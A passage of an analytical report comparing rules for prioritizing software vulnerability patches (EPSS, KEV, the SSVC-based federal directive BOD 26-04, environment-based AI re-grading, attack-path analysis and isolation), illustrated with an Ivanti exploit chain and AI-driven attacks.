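EPSS adapts in two ways, at very different speeds. F5 Labs distinguishes the inputs the model uses every day from those its developers use to train it. The daily inputs are facts about each flaw, such as whether exploit code is public, and training determines how much each fact counts. If someone publishes an exploit written by an AI system, the flaw's score can rise the next day. But if attackers start using flaws that have no public exploit code, the daily inputs won't show it, and the scores will stay low until the developers retrain the model.

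The daily inputs change the scores. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared rankings from 7 and 30 days after publication, using the same version of EPSS throughout. In the 2025 group, 13.5% of the flaws on the day-30 list were not on the day-7 list. In early 2026 it was 15.4%. There was more movement further down the ranking. In early 2026, a tenth of all flaws moved up or down by more than 18.7% of the ranking's length, compared with 7.6% in 2025. This shows that EPSS responds to new information, but it doesn't show that EPSS responds before attackers do.

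The evidence on timing is mostly unfavorable. Netzer found that 54% of all the movement in the EPSS scores of 22 flaws over six months came on the second day after a KEV listing. Attackers had exploited eight of the 22 before CISA listed them. According to ReversingLabs, Purdue University researcher Rianna Parla compared severe flaws in KEV with their EPSS histories and concluded that EPSS is more of a trailing indicator than a predictive one. Parla did find cases in which EPSS gave a warning before the listing. Both studies start from flaws in KEV, where EPSS performs worse than on sensor data.

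#### The case for retraining

Retraining works in the related field of malware classification. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments that compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a detector signaled that the data had changed. Retraining on a signal was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining regularly. EPSS's developers could use a similar detector to decide when a new version is needed. But malware analysts can usually determine whether a program is malicious by examining it, whereas examining a flaw can't establish that no one has secretly exploited it.

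EPSS version 5 did much better than version 4 on the same data, which is consistent with the claim that retraining restores accuracy. However, the developers also changed the method, and they haven't published how much of the gain came from newer data. They could measure that by retraining version 4 on recent data without changing anything else.

Automated attackers may also be easier to forecast than careful human ones. If AI makes attacks easy to run, some groups will probably try them against every address they can find, and sensors are good at detecting such widespread attempts. Sensors record an attempt the same way whether a person or a program chose the flaw, so EPSS could learn which flaws AI systems tend to target without data on whether an AI was involved.

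In a security guide from April, Anthropic advised defenders to fix the flaws in KEV and then "use EPSS to prioritize the rest." An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, supports this advice and argues that only a predictive model can cope with so many findings. It also argues that the most valuable instrument a security program can build is a feedback loop comparing what the organization prioritized with what attackers exploited, because without one the organization's errors persist.

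#### The case against

Retraining EPSS adds information only about attacks that sensors record and that involve a flaw with a CVE. The Ivanti chain met neither condition at first, so no retraining schedule would have produced a useful score for its lowest-rated flaw in time.

The model is also slow to reflect new attacker behavior. The developers trained version 3 on 12 months of history. If they did the same for version 5, announced on May 13, at most about five weeks of its training data came after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Any resulting change in attackers' methods would have had little influence on the model. Version 4 was in use for 15 months. If version 5 lasts as long, defenders will rely until September 2027 on patterns that mostly predate any such change.

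Attackers can also respond to the scores. Netzer suggests that some may take advantage of defenders' slowness to patch flaws with low EPSS scores, but gives no examples. Attackers do have an incentive to do this, and an automated system that chooses among many possible links could easily factor in the public EPSS score. A low score would then make a flaw more attractive, and EPSS would partly cause the shift in attacks that it was failing to predict.

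One possible remedy is to learn from what AI systems can exploit, without waiting for attackers to use those systems on victims. Shaikh notes that no automated system feeds the results of exploitation attempts back into scoring models at scale, and offers the graded results of AI agents' attempts as data for this. But Shaikh's agents triggered almost every flaw they could set up a test for, so the data would help only if they also showed which flaws are worth an attacker's trouble.

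### What a fair test would need

A test of whether EPSS can anticipate automated chaining would have to start with FIRST's published scores, saved each day before anyone knew the outcomes. The researchers would decide in advance what share of flaws to select, which outcome to count and how long to follow up. They would report coverage, efficiency and the base rate. They would also run the old version of EPSS alongside the new one, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a change in coverage came from the attackers or from a better method.

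The test would also need about 80 exploited flaws from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in coverage from 40% to 20%. Martinuz and Ceravolo had 40 and 11. Sensor data would supply thousands, but they are the records most likely to miss the later flaws in a chain. The best outcome data would be incident investigations that listed every flaw the attackers used, the order in which they used them, and any evidence that software had chosen them. No public collection of this kind seems to exist.

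Nobody appears to have run such a test. Martinuz and Ceravolo's study comes closest, but it uses only version 4 scores, and they had already explored part of the early 2026 data before fixing their final plan. They propose a further test on new flaws, with the statistical analysis specified before anyone sees the results. In November 2026, Ullah and colleagues still called for a public benchmark that separates training and test data by date and fixes the period in which exploitation counts. Either project would show whether EPSS has kept its accuracy on single flaws, but could show whether it identifies flaws that attackers chain only if the outcome data also recorded which flaws were used together.

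## Rules proposed in place of the severity cutoff

Several replacements for the severity cutoff are already available, and one is mandatory for US federal agencies. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on attacks that chained flaws, and security teams have to choose this month's repairs long before anyone does. Many of the people recommending these rules sell related products.

### KEV first, then EPSS

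Anthropic recommended the simplest replacement in April 2026. A team first patches everything in CISA's KEV catalog, then everything above an EPSS threshold that the team chooses. Anthropic says this turns thousands of open CVEs into "a manageable queue", according to CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026).

The most vocal support has come from people who helped build EPSS. Michael Roytman, one of its original creators and the chief technology officer of Empirical Security, compares it to a weather forecast, which saves people from carrying an umbrella every day. Ed Bellis, the company's chief executive, told CSO Online he knew of no earlier case of a language model developer endorsing a purpose-built forecasting model for vulnerability triage. Empirical Security sells more detailed forecasts, so it benefits when teams adopt EPSS. But tests against real attacks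 mostly support the main claim for EPSS, since it has usually caught more exploited flaws than CVSS for the same amount of work.

The advice doesn't include a threshold, although Gordeychik's counts show how much depends on the choice.

Ramy Houssaini, chief cyber solutions officer of Cloudflare, rejects both scores as "fundamentally outdated". Houssaini argues that EPSS relies on 30 days of old data while AI has cut the time to exploitation to minutes, so organizations should switch to real-time defense. This misdescribes EPSS, because 30 days is the period it forecasts, not the history it is trained on. The complaint about lag is fairer, because EPSS scores often rise only after CISA has listed a flaw.

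The claim about minutes is weaker. The same article cites a projection by Zero Day Clock that the mean time to exploitation will fall from 2.3 years in 2018 to one hour this year and one minute by 2028. A projected average is a poor guide to the many old flaws that attackers still use. In August, for example, CISA added two flaws from 2015 to KEV. Teams still have to rank such flaws, and a score that takes a few days to update is fast enough for that.

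Aaron Weismann, the security chief of Main Line Health, points out that hospitals, utilities and government bodies run old hardware and software that they can't patch immediately, so even a shorter list may be more than they can act on.

The rule catches chained flaws mainly through its KEV half. The Ivanti flaw that scored 4.3 would have gone to the front of the queue on October 30, when CISA listed it, but that was 27 days after attackers started using it. Until then the team would have depended on EPSS, which doesn't account for chains. The rule therefore protects organizations that attackers haven't yet hit with a known chain, but does little for the chain's first victims.

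### A filter made from three scores

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes a decision tree that also uses CVSS. ("Chaining" refers to applying filters one after another, not to chained flaws.) A flaw passes the first step if it is in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. It passes the second if its CVSS score is at least 7.0. A flaw that passes both is classed as urgent.

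They tested the tree on 28,377 CVEs published over 13 months, using security vendors' public reports to identify which flaws had been exploited. The tree covered 85.6% of the exploited flaws, compared with 90 to 100% for rules that used CVSS alone, but it was 14 to 18 times as efficient. They estimated that it cut urgent work by about 95%. These figures are consistent, since a list one-twentieth as long that still includes most of the exploited flaws has to be nearly 20 times as efficient.

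Some of that success must come from using KEV as an input. CISA lists a flaw because someone has exploited it, and vendors report many of the same attacks, so a rule that selects everything in KEV gets some correct answers without any forecasting. Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts show roughly how much this can help. Of the 132 flaws in their 2025 group that entered KEV, 92 were already there 30 days after publication. The top 5% by EPSS caught 16 of the other 40, for 40% coverage. Counting the 92 as well raises coverage to 108 of 132, or 82%, with no improvement in forecasting.

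The 40% is the better guide to how many flaws a team would fix before anyone reports an attack. The 82% includes flaws that attackers were already using, and fixing those still helps an organization the attackers haven't reached. The 85.6% coverage probably includes both kinds of flaw too. The share predicted in advance depends on how many of the KEV listings and high EPSS scores came before the first reported attack.

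KEV and EPSS seem to complement each other. Shimizu and Hashimoto report that using both caught 48 exploited flaws that a team would apparently have missed with only one. They used EPSS version 3 and expect later versions to fit into the tree without changing its structure, but anyone who adopts the tree now would have to reset the EPSS threshold of 0.088.

The second step handles chains poorly because it brings back the severity cutoff. It assumes that a flaw under active attack may still be less urgent if it requires high privileges and does limited damage, but many links in chains fit that description. The Ivanti flaw with a score of 4.3 would pass the first step and fail the second, even though CISA had confirmed that attackers were using it. By Beardsley's count, about one in six KEV entries is rated Medium or Low, and the tree would set all of them aside.

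A supporter of the tree could reply that it would still select the other two Ivanti flaws, and that breaking one link in a chain is often enough to stop the attack, though not when the high-scoring link is a zero-day.

### Federal deadlines based on SSVC

Shimizu and Hashimoto object that SSVC requires someone to assess every flaw by hand. CISA's June 10 directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), applies SSVC's approach to the whole federal civilian government but avoids most of that work. According to CISA, it publishes the answers to three of the directive's four yes-or-no questions for every CVE, so each agency has to answer only whether the vulnerable machine is publicly exposed.

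The directive replaced BOD 22-01, the 2021 order that created KEV. According to Tenable, the old order gave agencies 14 days to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE dated from before the order. The new deadlines depend on KEV status, on exposure, on whether attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them, and on whether the flaw gives total or partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations:

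| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

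"Check" means the agency must also examine the machine for signs of a break-in. Under CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, agencies are to collect the evidence before they install the patch and finish a report within 72 hours of the KEV listing. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the full timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that authorizes cloud services for government use, has set the same deadline for its providers.

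#### Why two Ivanti flaws had different deadlines

On Friday, October 30, CISA added the two remaining flaws in the Ivanti chain to KEV. Agencies had to fix CVE-2026-111357 by November 2 and look for signs of compromise, but had until November 13 to fix CVE-2026-118527 (Zorz, 2026, *CISA to federal agencies*). Zorz gives no reason for the difference, but the deadlines are 3 and 14 days after the listing, and the reasons for both are in the table.

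Ivanti's device has to be reachable from the internet, and both flaws were in KEV, so the first row applies. CVE-2026-111357 gives an attacker complete control, so the deadline is three days and a check is required, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. CVE-2026-118527 only lets a logged-in user put a file on the device, which is partial control, so the deadline is 14 days if attackers can't reliably automate the attack.

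The table therefore treats the links separately, just as CVSS does. The chain gave outsiders total control of an exposed device, so a deadline set for the chain would have been November 2 for both flaws. The difference in deadlines probably mattered little here, because Ivanti had already released patches for both. But an agency that fixed only what was due would have left the file flaw open for another 11 days.

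The deadlines are also in calendar days, so weekends count. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, predicted in June that people who publish serious bulletins on Fridays would become very unpopular. The Ivanti listing gave agencies a weekend to meet its deadline.

#### How well the deadlines work

The main evidence for the directive concerns workload. Tenable reports that in a trial at one large civilian agency, CISA found that 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The trial doesn't show how many exploited flaws would end up among those that could wait, which we would need to know to compare the directive with EPSS or a severity cutoff.

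CISA says it publishes SSVC answers for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, wrote on the day of the directive that only 45.8% of CVEs had them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own version of the answers, and doesn't say whether the figure includes CVEs from before CISA's program began in 2024. Carpenter also noted that the answers had never covered all CVEs and that few commercial scanners could use them. NIST had promised to start adding them to the NVD on June 17.

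Where answers exist, they can be wrong at first. On June 30, Citrix patched a flaw in its NetScaler gateways that it described as causing instability. On August 14, researchers showed that an outsider could use it to run code, and attacks began soon afterwards, according to ComplianceHub. Under Citrix's description, the flaw would have counted as one that gave partial control of an exposed machine and was not in KEV. If the deadline were counted from the patch date, it would have been July 14 for an automatable flaw and August 29 for one that wasn't. Whether the deadline fell a month before the attacks or after they began would therefore have depended on whether the flaw was judged automatable.

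The law firm Wiley Rein, in its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule for everyone. Three days is a long way from current practice. Agencies have some room, because the deadline depends on the circumstances. For example, if an agency takes a machine off the internet, the deadline for a listed flaw that gives total control but isn't automatable goes from 3 days to 14. However, the security company runZero points out that people still disagree about what counts as publicly exposed.

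The firm also objects that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The table partly covers the first group, since an unlisted flaw still has a three-day deadline if it is exposed and automatable and gives total control, but the table doesn't cover the second.

#### Exposure and internal links

Exposure, unlike a severity score, gives some idea of where a flaw comes in a chain, because an outside attacker usually has to start with a machine that outsiders can reach. The directive puts those machines first, which is a better way to break chains than fixing the highest-scoring flaws wherever they are.

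The table's weakness is its bottom row, which lets a flaw that gives total control of an internal machine wait for the next upgrade if it isn't in KEV and attackers can't automate it. Flaws that turn limited access into full control often fit that description, and attackers can reuse them in many chains. The two flaws from 2015 that CISA added to KEV on August 26 are of this kind. ComplianceHub describes them as useless to an attacker who isn't already on the machine. Until they were added, an agency following the table could have left both on its internal machines indefinitely. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix them, compared with three days for the NetScaler flaw it added the same day.

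AI could also change the answers to the automation question. If attackers' tools improved so much that every flaw counted as automatable, the two left-hand columns would no longer apply and the "next upgrade" category would disappear. The 60% of flaws that CISA's trial agency could put off would all have a 60-day deadline, and the directive would lose much of the reduction in work that makes the short deadlines feasible. CISA cites attackers' use of AI as a reason for the directive, but the deadlines will reflect improvements in attackers' tools only if CISA updates the answers for each CVE.

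### Judging each flaw in its own environment

The rules so far use facts that are the same for every organization, except for public exposure. Other proposals would rank a flaw by what an attacker could do with it on a particular network.

The largest recent test is *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (2026), by Goldberg and Engelberg of the company Sola Security. It covers findings, the alerts that cloud security products raise when something in a customer's cloud account breaks a rule. Some findings concern vulnerable software, but many concern settings, such as a firewall rule that admits traffic from anywhere. Across 99,073 findings, each of the 599 product rules assigned the same severity every time.

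An AI agent reviewed 9,967 findings rated High, from two products in eight companies' live environments. For each finding, the agent worked out how an attacker might use the problem, then looked for evidence in the affected resource's settings, in whatever was connected to it, and in data from other security products. It could lower a rating if it found one property that offset the problem. To raise one, it needed evidence that the problem was worse than usual and had to check that no firewall or other safeguard would block the attack. It could not treat an empty search result as a sign of safety.

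The agent lowered the ratings of 58.5% of the findings, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. About 4,100 of the 9,967 would still be High or Critical, so the urgent queue would shrink by nearly 60%. In one case, a product had flagged an exploitable software package in a cloud service. The agent found that no copy of the service was running, but lowered the finding to Medium rather than further because someone could start the service again. It raised a finding from the same rule to Critical in another environment where the package was in use.

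For 62 of the 138 rules, the agent raised the severity of some findings and lowered that of others, so correcting each rule's standard rating could not have replaced the checks. About half of the agent's decisions relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource.

The researchers then checked the deciding facts directly in live cloud accounts. The facts held for 99.4% of the verdicts they could check, or for 81.8% if every unchecked verdict counts as wrong. This is good evidence that the agent didn't invent its reasons. It's weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because a server may be unreachable from the internet and still not deserve a Medium rating. Goldberg and Engelberg had no incident records, and they acknowledge that they can't show whether attackers are more likely to use the findings the agent raised.

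The study also provides little evidence about minor flaws that form chains. Every finding started at High, so the results can't show how many Medium or Low findings the agent would have raised. Lowering ratings could even hide flaws that form part of a chain. Among the re-graded findings whose deciding facts the researchers could check, about a quarter depended on the resource being unreachable from the internet, which is reassuring only until an intruder gets into the network by another route. The agent made some allowance for this in the paper's main example, where it lowered the rating by only one level because machines inside the network could still reach the resource.

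#### Looking for attack paths

The most direct proposal about chains comes from Stephens, founder of the security testing company Haksec. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens proposes that teams check how confirmed findings connect, and move a medium-severity flaw to the top of the queue if it completes a path to something valuable.

The evidence is a story from Stephens's own work. In one afternoon of testing a web application, Stephens found three flaws, rated medium, low and informational, that together gave access to credentials for the customer's cloud environment. The report to the customer listed them as one critical finding. Stephens also cites a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection, an attack that feeds hidden instructions to an AI system, but that figure does not measure chaining. HackerOne published the article and sells the kind of validation the article recommends.

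The difficulty is the number of possible combinations. A search that finds no path doesn't prove that none exists, and a tool can't search machines that are missing from the inventory. ComplianceHub blames incomplete inventories for the survival of those 2015 flaws.

AI makes part of the search easier for defenders too. When Cloudflare confirms a bug in code that many of its programs share, it assigns an AI agent to each program to find out whether outside input can reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage of its process. However, Cloudflare was working with its own source code, and organizations that buy their software usually don't have the source code.

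#### Local forecasts

Empirical Security recommends training a forecasting model on each organization's own data to supply the local knowledge that EPSS lacks (*Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*). The company sells such models, which use an organization's assets, defenses, attack data and repair history. O'Reilly makes the same case and adds that this knowledge gives defenders an advantage over attackers. The two articles share several phrases, so they probably aren't independent.

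Neither article reports how accurate a local model is. Such a model could well be inaccurate, because a single organization may see only a handful of successful attacks in a year, while EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited flaws. A local model could use attempted attacks instead, but those mostly show what attackers try at the edge of the network, and the later links in a chain are inside it. The search for attack paths is the only environment-based proposal that deals directly with combinations of flaws.

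### Making single flaws matter less

The remaining proposal is to depend less on choosing the right flaw to patch. One way is to patch everything faster. Cloudflare has spoken to more than one security team that now aims to have a patch running within two hours of a CVE's publication, which it thinks is a mistake. If regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything, takes a day, a team can only meet that target by skipping it. Cloudflare warns that the bugs released this way tend to be worse than the ones the patches were meant to fix. When it let an AI model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

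That is an argument against extreme speed, but organizations could patch much faster than they do now without patching within two hours. Those that updated their NetScaler gateways in early July were safe from the August attacks without any forecast, and had about six weeks to test the patch. With quarterly updates, a new patch waits about 45 days on average and up to 90. ComplianceHub recommends patching internet-facing devices as soon as a fix is available, whatever its first severity rating. Faster patching also helps against chains, because it removes links without anyone having to identify them. However, it takes staff time, which is already scarce.

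Cloudflare would rather make flaws harder to exploit while they remain open. It recommends defenses in front of an application that stop an attack from reaching the bug, and designs in which a flaw in one part of a program doesn't give access to the rest. It also wants organizations to be able to install a fix everywhere at once, without waiting for each team. Houssaini makes a version of the same argument in calling for real-time defense.

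Isolation works better against chains than any ranking does, because a barrier between two systems can break a chain even if nobody knows about either flaw. It could protect against a zero-day followed by an old minor flaw, which neither a severity queue nor EPSS handles well. Isolation may be the main option for hospitals and others with equipment they can't patch.

Cloudflare gives no measurements to support this advice, and it sells products that do what it recommends. Anthropic's tests provide some outside evidence, with mixed results. The Linux kernel's layered defenses held against Mythos Preview's attempts to attack it from another machine, but a web browser's barriers did not hold. Barriers are also software, with flaws of their own. Ivanti Connect Secure was one such barrier, and further barriers behind it could have limited what the attackers did with the credentials they stole.
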